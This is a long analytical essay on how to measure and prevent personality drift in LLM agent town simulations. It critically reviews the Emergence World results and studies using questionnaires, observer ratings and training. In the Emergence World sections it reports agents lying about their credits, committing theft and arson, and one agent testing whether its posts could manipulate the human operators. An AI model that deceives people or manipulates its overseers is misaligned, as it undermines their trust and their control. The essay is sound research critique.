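### Was personality measured?

Akkil and colleagues score the towns on eleven indicators: survival, crime, voting, places visited, tools used, public writing, relationships, the economy, new constitutional articles, dishonesty and new tools. None measures personality. Yet Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' explanation that the models committed crimes because they had time to evolve "distinct personality traits".

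The timing counts against that explanation for the Grok town, where fighting began within hours, before its residents had much time to evolve. If Grok played Flora as a thief from the first evening, she may not have drifted at all.

The software kept material that could have shown drift. Every prompt included a numbered list of the resident's personality traits and a section called the "soul", where residents could add or remove core beliefs. The town's constitution also allowed them to redefine themselves. Comparing each resident's soul on the first and last days would at least have measured change in stated values.

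Emergence AI ran each version of the town several times but doesn't say how many, and the published results come from one run of each. The company reports that the exact numbers varied between runs but the general pattern in each town did not, so the contrast between no crimes and 683 is unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller differences are less reliable, especially since a town's ten residents provoke one another and so aren't independent cases. Emergence AI declines to make causal claims about the models.

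### What company did to conduct

The mixed town offers a test of influence, because the same models also had towns to themselves. Akkil and colleagues calculated what share of each model's actions broke the rules on violence, theft and arson:

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

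They attribute the large drop for Grok to restraint learned from a "low-violation majority". When they turn to Claude, however, they describe the same town as having a "high-violation majority". By number of residents, the first description is the better one, since Flora and Mira, both played by Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 violations that the paper lists by resident. (Emergence AI's report has 352 crimes for this town, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two totals.)

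Grok may have improved for reasons other than restraint. In its own town, Grok played all ten characters, including Flora and Anchor, whose roles encourage confrontation. In the mixed town, it played only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. The fights in the Grok town were also chains of retaliation, so a resident with calmer neighbors would have fewer attacks to retaliate against. A fairer comparison would use only the three characters that Grok played in both towns, and count only the violations they started.

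The model alone didn't determine how often characters broke the rules. Gemini played Flora, Mira and Anchor in the same town, but Flora broke the rules in 7.8 percent of her actions, Mira in 3.1 percent and Anchor in 0.6 percent. Anchor's rate is strikingly low for a character whose role description recommends physical confrontation. But it is based on only about 500 actions, compared with more than 3,000 for Mira, so Anchor may have died before the worst of the violence.

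### What the Claude agents did

Emergence AI reports that Claude-based agents, peaceful among themselves, "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" when they lived with agents running on other models. According to the log counts in Akkil and colleagues, only Kade, the risk researcher, did this, and only on the tenth day. Kade intimidated Flora once and stole from her twice, after she had burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions. The other Claude resident, a community anchor named Lovely, committed none.

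The count by itself is weak evidence that company changed Kade. In the Claude town, Kade had taken 1,826 actions without a violation. At the rate seen in the mixed town, the chance of that would have been

(1 − 3/4,122)^1,826 ≈ 0.26

or about one in four. The circumstances are more convincing, because all three acts were aimed at the resident who had burned Kade's home, and nobody in the Claude town ever burned anything.

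The company calls this learning unsafe norms from peers, but retaliation is a simpler description. If Kade had absorbed the town's norms, we would expect Kade to steal from other residents too, or at least to steal more in the following days. A normally peaceful person might also lash out at an arsonist without a change in character, and Kade's role description includes taking risks that others avoid.

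Lovely's conduct shows that a character can also persist when other agents behave badly. Her role was to be the town's memory and conscience. On the twelfth day, amid the fires, she published a statistical study of the residents' behavior that built on earlier papers, including one by Kade. She also laid bricks for a monument to residents who had died. The prompt repeated her role on every turn, which must have helped her stay in character.

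Whether mixed company made the Claude agents worse also depends on which bad behavior one counts. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies of any town. In 18 messages, residents begged for credits and claimed to have none when the town's ledger showed they had some, although many of these messages repeated one claim to several neighbors. Akkil and colleagues confirmed no lies by Claude agents in the mixed town. Only two Claude agents lived there, so this could easily be chance, but a general decline in their behavior would have produced more lying.

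### Mira's last vote

Mira, the behavior analyst, became the best-known resident of Emergence World by casting the deciding vote for her own removal. In her diary, she called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Press accounts disagree about which town this happened in. The Romanian report *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual* places it in the Gemini town, while Huxiu's Chinese account, *让5个AI文明自己活15天，Claude建成了乌托邦，Grok四天团灭* (2026), places it in the mixed town.

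The removal almost certainly happened in the mixed town. Nobody can have been removed from the Gemini town in the published run, because all ten of its residents were alive at the end and no town gained a new resident. The two towns are easy to confuse because every town had a Mira, and Gemini played her in both of these.

According to Huxiu, Mira and Flora had declared themselves romantic partners and shared memories. When a change in economic policy led to three deaths on the fourth day, Mira called it a successful purge. The next day she burned down the police station. Her vote came later, after the town's government had broken down and her relationship with Flora had begun to fail.

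Mira's diary may not show that love and power changed her. Her assigned role from the start was to spread strategic information and engineer other residents' behavior, which would suit someone who welcomes a purge. Emergence AI also reports that she tested whether her billboard posts could manipulate the human operators. The company says it hadn't programmed this, but it is close to the role she was given. The published accounts include no early interview or list of her traits to compare with the diary.

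A follow-up experiment had seven towns and ran for 16 days. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that Emergence exposed the residents to phishing attacks and misinformation, and that some accepted false claims from other agents without checking them. Conversation influenced what these agents believed, but an agent can believe a false claim and keep the same traits and values.

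Moving a resident to another town would better test whether other agents change a resident's character or only its behavior. After the fires, a researcher could put Kade, with all memories intact, into the peaceful Claude town alongside a copy of Kade that had never left it. If both behaved alike, Flora had provoked Kade without changing Kade's character. If the returning Kade kept stealing from people who had done nothing, the change had persisted without the agents that caused it.

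## How well has character drift been measured?

Moving Kade back to the peaceful town would show little without a good way to compare Kade's character before and after. Researchers have used interviews, personality questionnaires, comparisons of profile texts, ratings by observers, and records of conduct. These methods can produce opposite results for the same agent at the same moment. The most careful measurements so far come from studies of isolated characters and single conversations. In most studies of towns, researchers have relied on one or two methods and known little about their error.

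### Interviews

Open-ended interview questions can reveal changes that nobody thought to look for. No standard questionnaire would have shown that Klaus, a sociology student, had started talking about medication development. Interviews also record how characters speak, such as Eddy's use of "yo".

Interviews miss any memory that the software fails to retrieve for that question. They are also a poor guide to behavior, since several Smallville residents said they were interested in Isabella's party and then made no plan to go. Nobody knows how reliable the answers are, because the published interviews give one answer per question instead of several from copies of the same resident. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) criticizes the wider field for presenting a few selected transcripts and seldom measuring how much results vary from run to run.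 It also warns that a plausible story can earn a high interview rating even if the agent's preferences are unstable.

### Questionnaires and the order of the questions

Questionnaires put every resident on the same scale and allow comparisons with people. They detect broad shifts in traits but miss changes in particular interests. Their error can also be as large as the changes researchers hope to find, as the calculation for *Evolving Agents* showed.

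Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave 25 open-source models questionnaires with the questions in 250 different random orders. They generated answers at the least random setting, so the variation came from question order. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

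A trait score averages several answers, which removes some of this error. With nine questions and independent errors, 0.3 would shrink to

0.3 / √9 = 0.1

That is still about the size of the average change in people after a major life event. The errors may not be independent either, because the models answered the questions in a single conversation and could see their earlier answers. Repeating the test with the questions in the same order would not reveal this source of error.

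The evidence is mixed on whether models answer more consistently when they can see their earlier answers. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, in *CAPE* (2025), found that seven models did, whereas Tosato and colleagues found that seeing earlier answers could greatly increase variation, especially in small models. Both could be right, because a model that follows its earlier answers will answer a questionnaire coherently, but its first few answers may then determine the rest.

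The error also depends on the character. In the same experiments, a Buddhist monk persona gave steadier answers than the ordinary assistant, and a persona with schizophrenia gave less steady ones. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* that more detailed profiles produce more stable and distinguishable Big Five scores. If John's profile grew longer during a simulation, his scores might become steadier for that reason alone. Researchers therefore need to estimate the error for each resident at both the start and the end of the simulation.

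Fresh copies of a character can give almost identical answers to a questionnaire even if the character's answers change later. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), 30 percent of the combinations of question and condition produced exactly the same score in all 50 runs. Yet the simulated patients' overall symptom scores rose in four of five models during a neutral conversation of nine exchanges.

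### A tendency to agree

A model may also pick answers toward one end of the scale regardless of the question. Questionnaire designers guard against this by mixing statements such as "I worry about things" with reversed ones such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second, while someone who tends to agree with any statement will agree with both.

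Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use this to separate the trait from the bias:

trait = midpoint + (average on ordinary items − average on reversed items) / 2

bias = (average on ordinary items + average on reversed items) / 2 − midpoint

Suppose John's answers on extraversion average 4.0 for the ordinary items and 3.4 for the reversed ones, on a scale with a midpoint of 3. His trait score is 3.3 and his bias is 0.7. A week later the averages are 4.4 and 3.8. His trait score is still 3.3, but his bias has risen to 1.1. On a questionnaire with only ordinary items, his extraversion score would have risen by 0.4, even though he had only become more likely to agree.

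Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models. Bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the systematic differences between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent among 20,993 people. More capable models were less biased, but still showed some bias.

These models had no personas, and the figures describe differences between models, whereas one model usually plays a whole town. Comparing John's scores before and after the simulation would cancel out that model's bias only if the bias stayed constant. It could plausibly grow in a town like Smallville, where Isabella accepted nearly everyone's suggestions.

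### Comparing profile texts

Comparing profiles takes almost no computation, so it can cover every revision by every resident. It works best when the software saves profiles on a schedule, as MicroVerse's did. The calculation gives the same result each time, but it doesn't show how much a model would reword the profile of a character who hadn't changed. AIvilization's similarity scores have this weakness, and they also can't detect when two phrases have the same meaning.

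Comparing versions of a character's profile misses changes that exist only in its memories or behavior. Tallam's assistant, for example, kept behaving differently after he restored its original description. If the software never alters the profile, the comparison will find no change.

### What the agent reports and what observers see

Observers can rate an agent's character as other residents see it. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared such ratings with self-reports in 18-turn conversations. Seven models played adults with strong, moderate or few signs of ADHD, and some runs had no persona. The other speaker asked simple questions and offered no opinions.

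At three points the agent filled in an ADHD questionnaire, and three language models rated the conversation on the observer's version of it. The raters did not see the persona's instructions. Scores run from 0 to 36:

| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signs | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate signs | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
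| Few signs | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| No persona | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The self-reports alone would suggest that nothing had changed, but the observers' scores for characters with strong signs fell by a fifth. The last row also shows that self-reports can mislead, since models with no persona reported moderate symptoms but showed hardly any.

Agreement among the model raters fell as the conversations went on, from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18, where 1 is perfect agreement. Five psychologists also rated 20 texts without knowing the personas, and their average ratings closely matched the models' (0.95). But each text was a single description of a workday, so this check doesn't show that the models were accurate late in a conversation, where the decline appeared.

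The raters also read the whole conversation up to each point, so their last rating was still partly based on the early turns. In a follow-up, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had raters judge each three-turn stretch separately. The agents answered their questionnaires in a side copy of the conversation, so the answers could not influence what they said next.

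In open conversations about a school day, observers' scores for characters with strong signs fell by 4.0 points over nine turns. In a second set of conversations, the researchers replaced the other speaker with a fixed list of questions about lectures, group work and homework, and the scores fell by only 0.1 points.

Much of the decline may therefore come from a change of subject. A student who has moved on from homework to weekend plans has less reason to mention losing concentration, even if the character is the same. But repeated questions about lectures may draw out a trait that the character would no longer show unprompted. The same problem arises in a town, where John looks helpful behind a pharmacy counter but may have nobody to help on an evening walk. Repeating fixed scenes would show whether he still reacts as he used to, and observing his free time would show whether he still looks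 for people to help.

### Stated beliefs and conduct

A character's stated beliefs are an unreliable guide to its actions, so it is better to observe the actions directly. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, tested this with the trust game, in which a player decides how much money to send to a stranger. Guan and colleagues used the same game. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues first asked a model how characteristics such as age, education and openness would affect the amount sent. The same model then played 50 personas with those characteristics.

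All three models correctly predicted whether more open personas would send more, but none correctly predicted the order for levels of education. When they had to give their predictions in dollars, they overestimated the share of the variation that openness would explain by about 55 percentage points.

In a second experiment, the model predicted what one persona would send over several rounds to a partner with a fixed strategy. For most combinations of model and partner, the errors grew as the model predicted further ahead, from one round to six. So asking John on Monday how he will treat his customers on Saturday may be a poor substitute for watching him that day.

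The three models date from 2024, and Mannekote and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason at length might do better. Their first experiment also measured what a model believed about groups of people, which isn't the same as a character's own values.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring personality in *The Personality Illusion*. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had almost no effect on whether they gave up their answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed. Giving in is a questionable measure of agreeableness, since a kind person can hold firm views, but the mismatch between self-reports and behavior extended beyond this task. Across 12 models, only about 24 percent of the links between self-reported traits and behavior were statistically significant, and barely half of those ran in the direction found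 in people. The largest Qwen model did much better, with 82 percent of its links in the human direction, so the mismatch may be smaller in newer models.

Logs of what agents did are complete and easy to count again, but they don't show why an agent acted. Kade's thefts look different once a reader knows about the fires, and some visits to the park in Smallville were only the software's response to an error. A low count of an action can also mean that the agent had few opportunities to do it.

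Artificial choice tasks can also be biased. Meyer and colleagues found that models often favored an option because of its label or position. When the risky option was sometimes A and sometimes B, the apparent consistency of the models' choices fell to about zero. A researcher who has John choose between two courses of action should therefore swap the labels half the time.

### Six workdays, 300 employees and 36 models

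Even with a perfect instrument, a researcher would still have to decide how much variation is normal. Vaid and Whillans address this in their October 2026 benchmark of 300 simulated employees. They based each employee's traits on published human averages and used the traits to calculate a usual level for each of the four states that the models rated, such as trust in the team. They also chose the circumstances behind each day's story at random.

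The rating models received the story and a portrait of the employee, and answered in the first person. The researchers tried 36 models from nine developers, and 34 finished.

The benchmark separates differences among people from variation within a person. One employee may usually trust the team more than another does, and each also has better and worse days. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that comes from the lasting differences:

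spread among people = total spread × √ICC

spread within a person = total spread × √(1 − ICC)

For the four states, the ICC in people is about 0.75. If trust scores had a total standard deviation of 0.8, the employees' usual levels would have a standard deviation of 0.69, and each employee's daily scores would vary around their usual level with a standard deviation of 0.40. A score 0.4 points below an employee's usual level on a single day would therefore be ordinary and not a sign of drift.

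| What the benchmark compared with people | Result |
|---|---|
| Use of the scale without crowding at its ends | All 34 models matched |
| Split between differences among people and variation within a person | 26 of 34 matched |
| Averages and spread of each state | Few matched |
| Correlations among the four states | Few matched |
| Overall pattern in which the states vary together | Few matched |
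| Carry-over from one day to the next | Six days were too short to tell |

No model met more than three of the six criteria. The failures on correlations among the states are somewhat uncertain, because some of the human figures used in that comparison were provisional.

The model's success on the split is less impressive because the prompt gave it each employee's baseline and typical range. A model could come close to the human split just by staying within that range.

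Larger models were not generally better at matching the human day-to-day spread. Gemma-2-27B, a medium-sized model, came within about 4 percent of the human figure. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B was off by a factor of about 1.5, but models with hundreds of billions of parameters also did worse than Gemma-2-27B.

The clearest failure was the weak link between an employee's circumstances and ratings. Vaid and Whillans subtracted each employee's own average before calculating the correlation, so that a generally cheerful employee with a generally easy job would not inflate the result. The correlation was 0.05 for the models, compared with 0.20 to 0.70 for humans. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation in ratings that circumstances predict, which is a quarter of one percent for the models and 4 to 49 percent for humans. The models' effects were tiny, but about 73 percent were in the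 right direction.

Vaid and Whillans attribute the low correlations partly to the choice of states, which vary little from day to day. When they tried exhaustion, fatigue and absorption in work, which vary more, the correlations rose to between 0.058 and 0.075, still far below the human range. The explanation also seems incomplete, because low variation alone doesn't force this kind of correlation toward zero. It measures how well circumstances predict whatever daily variation there is.

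Unlike agents in a simulated town, the benchmark's employees never interact. The prompt for each day contains the same portrait and no earlier ratings, so a change of character has little chance to build up. The benchmark can help a town study define an ordinary bad day, but it can't show whether John's character would stay the same after a month of bad days.

### Why 25 residents may count as four

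It is also easy to overestimate how much evidence a town provides, because changes in its residents are not independent. Suppose one chance remark leads Isabella to add a Shakespeare reading to her party. She mentions it to a dozen neighbors, and by evening they all say they are interested in literature. A researcher might count 13 changed characters, but all 13 changes came from one remark. Residents also share an underlying model, a map and public events.

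Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of residents and r is the correlation between the changes of two residents of the same town, compared with residents of other towns. With 25 residents and a correlation of 0.2, chosen here for illustration,

25 / (1 + 24 × 0.2) = 25 / 5.8 ≈ 4.3

For estimating the average change, the town carries about as much information as 4.3 independent residents.

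This can change a conclusion. Suppose the extraversion scores of 25 residents rise by 0.25 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across residents' individual changes. If the residents were independent, the standard error would be 0.5 / √25 = 0.10, and the rise would look well established. With an effective number of 4.3, the standard error is 0.24, and the rise could easily be chance.

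Making the town larger adds little information. With the same correlation of 0.2, 1,000 residents provide about as much information as five independent residents, and the limit for a town of any size is 1 / 0.2 = 5. Eight separate towns of 25 would provide as much as about 34 independent residents, with a fifth as many agents as the town of 1,000. The correlation might be lower in a big town where most residents never meet, but researchers can estimate it only by running several towns.

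### A sound test of drift

In the position paper *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should match their checks to their claims. They list consistency over time among the conditions for a reliable simulation. Of the 21 studies they reviewed, most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half explicitly examined how much the agents' behavior varied. Some drift in individual residents might not invalidate a study of a town's average opinion, but it would invalidate a study of how a stubborn minority resists persuasion, because that result depends on the minority staying stubborn.

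A test of whether a town changes its residents could go as follows:

1. Before the clock starts, save a copy of every resident. Give the copies a questionnaire with balanced wording and shuffled questions, a short interview, and a set of fixed scenes, such as a customer who can't afford his medicine.
2. Repeat the tests on the same copies, with nothing changed, to measure the error. Also test copies whose profiles say the same things in different words.
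3. Run the town in four versions: complete, without reflection, without conversation between residents, and without either. Remove reflection from the first morning, not only for the final interview.
4. Run several towns of each version, and treat each town as one case when comparing versions.
5. At fixed times, test new copies in the same way. The residents in the running town keep no memory of the test.
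6. Have raters judge the scenes in random order, without knowing the day or the version of the town. Compare their ratings with the log of what each resident did when similar opportunities arose.

If John changed in the complete towns and in those without reflection, but not in those without conversation, his neighbors would be the likely cause. If he changed about equally in all four versions, the cause would more likely be the underlying model or the rest of the software. Residents who never talk also collect fewer memories, so the researchers should give them other events in place of conversations.

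*PTCBENCH* (2026) tested each system five times in neutral conditions and found little variation, which makes the shifts it measured later easier to believe. After a change of location, conscientiousness scores fell by nearly 20 points in several cases for agents built with the software framework AutoGen, and by about 4 to 6 points for those built with another framework, CAMEL. These were reactions to a new setting, and a test of drift would also have to return the agents to the original one.

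The analysis should also separate drift from convergence. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) measured whether simulated people kept the same rank order on a set of values from one conversation to another, and found every model less stable than humans. Rank order alone can't reveal convergence, because if every resident moved halfway toward the town's average, the order would stay the same while the differences between residents halved. Researchers would also need to report the spread of the scores.

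Several studies have met some of these conditions:

| Study | Town or shared world? | Conditions met | Conditions partly met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Yes | None | Reflection removed, for the interview only |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Comparison without daily insights and rewriting | Baseline on day one; repeat tests, figures unpublished; conduct, from plans |
| Choi and colleagues | Yes | Several towns; conduct | None |
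| Ng and colleagues | Yes | Baseline | Several worlds, in the pilot only |
| Fan and colleagues | Yes | None | Baseline, from early portraits |
| Akkil and colleagues | Yes | Conduct | Several runs, one of each published |
| Alisch and colleagues | Yes | Several runs; conduct | Baseline, from saved copies |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Baseline; repeat test | Conduct, as hypothetical choices |
| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues | No | Several runs; blind raters | Baseline, taken after the conversation began |
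| Vaid and Whillans | No | Repeat test | Baseline, assigned by the researchers |

The studies of towns are weakest on repeat tests and blind raters. These are among the easiest conditions to add, because both can use saved copies of the residents without running the town again. Separating the effect of conversation from that of reflection would take new simulations.

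## What keeps a character stable, and what does that cost?

Saved copies would also let researchers test remedies for drift, for example by reminding one copy of John who he is and leaving another alone. So far, researchers have tried most remedies outside simulated towns.

| Where the remedy acts | What it does | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Repeats the persona text during a run, or advises on behavior | Conversations between two agents |
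| Stored memory | Keeps facts about identity apart from the record of events | A small simulated election, long dialogues and a party game |
| The weights, through a person's speech | Trains the model on transcripts | Simulated public meetings |
| The weights, through rewards | Trains the model to write lines that fit the persona | Conversations between two agents |
| The setting | Adds memories and wording that rule out unwanted reactions | Simulated psychology experiments |

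Only the election comes close to a town, and it had five agents and lasted seven simulated hours.

### Repeating the persona

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of reminding a model which character it is playing. The model played a student with strong or moderate signs of ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four models that could not see the persona text rated those messages for symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. The experiment covered 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each.

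Some students received the full persona text again, and others received a two-sentence reminder to stay in character. The text or reminder came either three times on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. In another version, a second model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a few sentences about what the student should show more or less of. Each intervention stayed in the prompt for only one reply.

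| Intervention | First score | Last score | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, on schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, on schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific advice, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers only the period after the second rating, when the interventions could begin to work. The fitted rates imply that scores had fallen by about 8 points by then. Over the whole conversation, specific advice reduced the average fall by 61 percent, from 19.9 points to 7.7.

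The effect of a reminder wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, scores fell by about 5 points between ratings when no reminder came, and hardly changed when one did. The first figure includes the steep early decline, so it exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Waiting for drift before intervening gave no overall advantage and typically led to four or five interventions instead of three.

The success of specific advice is harder to interpret because the same 18 questionnaire items guided the advice and measured the result. A student told to mention fidgeting will score higher on fidgeting, even if the portrayal hasn't improved in other ways. Leins and colleagues warn that a stable portrayal is not necessarily a valid one. The advice aimed to restore the student's first ratings, so if the model had played the persona badly from the start, the advice would have preserved the mistake.

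A change of subject is probably not the whole reason such scores fall. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had found almost no decline when a fixed list of questions kept the student on the subject of school. But in this experiment the friend had instructions to stay on lectures, group work and homework, and the scores still fell by 20 points.

A town like Smallville would probably gain less from these reminders, because its software already puts a description of the resident into most prompts. Which description the software repeats matters more. If the latest rebuild of John's description has turned him into a gardener, repeating it will keep him one.

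### Keeping identity apart from events

In the earlier example of John's memories, a recent chat about a garden outranked the older fact that he loves to help people. *ID-RAG* (Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by storing identity separately, as a network of short facts about an agent's beliefs, traits and values. Before the agent acts, a model selects the kinds of facts relevant to the situation, such as political views. The software then finds matching facts, turns them into sentences like "Alice is politically Conservative" and adds them to the prompt alongside the usual memories.

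The test was set in the fictional town of Riverbend on the day of a mayoral election. In one version, the two candidates, Alice and Bob, had identity networks. The comparison version used the Smallville architecture. By the fourth hour, the candidates with networks recalled their identities better with all three models tested. The simulation with networks also settled faster, by 19 percent with GPT-4o and 58 percent with GPT-4o mini.

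Recall is a weak test here because the software puts the answer in the prompt, as it does with Eddy Lin's trait adjectives. The researchers also wrote the networks by hand and didn't change them during the run. The design allows updates, but an updated network could drift just as a rewritten profile can.

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AI YOU Town*, do update the stored identity. Their prototype is a town for "digital twins" of real users. It keeps up to 20 recent turns of dialogue word for word, compresses older ones into summaries of events, and draws general conclusions from those summaries. A separate text, the memory anchor, holds the character's identity, manner of speech, values, limits and recent commitments. Every ten turns, a model revises the anchor using the recent dialogue and is instructed to keep it close to any target traits.

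The tests of the anchor took place outside the town. In dialogues of 100 turns with eight fictional characters, a model acting as judge rated fidelity to the character at 4.48 out of 5 with the anchor and 3.61 with a fixed persona prompt. The anchor had its largest advantage in manner of speech. The second test was a 100-turn game of Werewolf, in which seven agents accuse and try to deceive one another. Lin and colleagues measured how far their Big Five scores were from their targets:

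| Model | With the anchor | With a fixed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.008 | 0.036 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.015 | 0.013 |

The system scores traits from 0 to 1. If these figures use that scale, the largest deviation is only about 0.14 points on a five-point questionnaire, so there was little drift to prevent. Some of the benefit may also have come from the shorter prompt rather than the anchor, because the agents with the anchor received only the recent part of the dialogue, while the agents with a fixed prompt received all of it.

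### Repeated estimates of a trait

AI YOU Town also estimates a user's traits again and again from conversation, and uses the results to set up or steady the user's twin. Each new reading comes with a confidence between 0 and 1, and the software combines it with the previous estimate:

variance of a reading = 1 − confidence (but at least 0.001)

weight of the new reading = (1 / its variance) / (1 / its variance + 1 / variance of the old estimate)

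new estimate = old estimate + weight × (reading − old estimate)

In an invented example, a quiet user has an estimated extraversion of 0.30 with a variance of 0.10. After a lively evening, the model gives a reading of 0.80 with a confidence of 0.6. The reading has a variance of 0.4 and gets a weight of 0.2, so the estimate rises to 0.40, a sensibly small change after one evening.

But the estimate becomes more certain with every reading, and the formula never discounts old ones. After 100 readings with the same confidence, a new one has a weight of less than 1 percent. If all of them had been 0.30 and the user then became permanently more outgoing, it would take another 104 readings of 0.80 to move the estimate halfway, because the formula treats personality as constant. To help the twin keep up with its user, a designer could let the variance grow a little between readings.

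On social-media posts by people with known Big Five scores, the full method with GPT-5.4 was only slightly more accurate than simply asking the model, with an average error of 0.265 compared with 0.268. The method was more useful for estimating how uncertain each score was.

### Training on a person's speech

Further training can change a model's habits, whereas a prompt can only steer the ones it already has. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) transcribed recordings of public meetings from an appeals court in Washington, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand, and labeled each speaker. They then trained three large models to write a particular speaker's next turn from the preceding conversation, and had the models simulate new meetings.

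A separate program was trained on real transcripts to recognize who was speaking. Drift was measured as the change in how often it named the right person between the first and last tenths of each simulated meeting. This change averaged 0.128 when the models had only a persona prompt and 0.080 after the models were trained.

That is a reduction of more than a third, but training reduced the drift in only 12 of 18 comparisons. If training had no effect and each comparison were an independent coin toss, a result at least that good would occur about one time in eight. The clearest improvement was in the court simulations, where one model with only a prompt lost 0.383 and its trained version lost 0.034. The LLaMA model was stable without training. Some trained speakers became easier to recognize as the meeting went on, perhaps because a longer conversation looked more like the training examples.

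A character can also be weak even when its score is stable. In the main results, the program recognized only 11 to 20 percent of turns from models given just a prompt, and 20 to 33 percent from trained models.

Training speakers to sound more like real people did not reliably make them act consistently either. When the prompts labeled what each turn was doing, such as proposing a motion, LLaMA speakers voted in line with their stated views 92.5 percent of the time before training and 74 percent after. Training also requires a great deal of real speech. A simulation of an existing council can use recordings, but a designer would first have to invent speech for a fictional character like John Lin.

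### Rewarding lines that fit the persona

Reinforcement learning doesn't require transcripts of a real person. The software scores what a model writes and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring text more likely. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, used another model as the judge and scored a conversation as

consistency = lines that fit the persona / all lines by that character

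Researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to play a chat partner, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient in therapy. The models were inconsistent in the initial conversations, even though these included reminders to stay in role and the software regenerated replies when an agent forgot its role. After training, consistency was 58.5 percent higher for the chat partner, 20.6 percent for the student and 37.6 percent for the patient.

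These are relative increases. The chat partner's score would rise from about 0.62 to 0.98, the student's from 0.82 to 0.99 and the patient's from 0.66 to 0.90, based on the scores published for the untrained model. Scores stayed high in longer conversations of up to 60 turns. The same measure was used as the training reward and the main test, which favors the trained model, but human ratings supported the improvement.

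The patient role shows both a benefit and a possible drawback of the method. Untrained models tend to play a depressed patient who recovers after a few kind words, which is useless for training a therapist. But the score compares every line with the original persona, so it would also count against a patient who gradually improved for good reasons. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats identity as static and may penalize justified changes.

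They also defined a second measure, which marks a line as inconsistent if it contradicts anything the character said earlier, but they did not use it for the main training. In a town, it would cause trouble within days because it would penalize characters for changing. If John said on Monday that he doesn't garden, then took it up and said on Friday that he does, the second statement would be marked inconsistent.

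### When characters should change

Some simulations fail because the characters change too little. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) re-created three classic experiments in which people's attitudes shift to fit what they have done or expect to do. In one, people choose between two products they like about equally and afterward rate the chosen one more highly. The original participants raised their ratings by 0.86 points on average. Simulated participants played by a plain model, Gemma 2, raised theirs by only 0.20.

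In another experiment, participants expected to have to eat a dead worm, then learned that they could measure it instead. In the original study, 80 percent ate it anyway, but none of the plain actors did. The researchers then gave other actors reasoning steps based on one of three psychological theories, such as looking for a conflict between their beliefs and behavior and a way to resolve it. Between 60 and 86 percent of these actors ate the worm, depending on the theory.

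Getting these results took a lot of adjustment because the model's modern values kept interfering. Actors rejected consumer gadgets out of distrust of surveillance or capitalism, treated a boring task as meditation, and objected to the worm on grounds of animal or research ethics. The researchers therefore changed what the actors remembered and how the experimenter explained things. They gave actors in the product study a memory of having no ethical concerns, and gave those doing the boring task a memory of finding it tedious.

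Such memories stop a character from drifting toward the model's opinions, but they also partly determine the outcome. The researchers kept adjusting until the actors reproduced the known effects, so the match with the original studies shows that a particular combination of actor and setting can produce the effect, but it is not independent evidence that the actors resemble people.

At first, every actor in the worm study began the day in a library, which the researchers had chosen as a neutral place. Many then behaved like academics and worried about research procedures. One adjustment, letting each actor start somewhere that suited its character, reduced the problem. A town designer might therefore keep John more consistent by starting his day at the pharmacy than by adding another adjective to his profile.

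### A life that repeats itself

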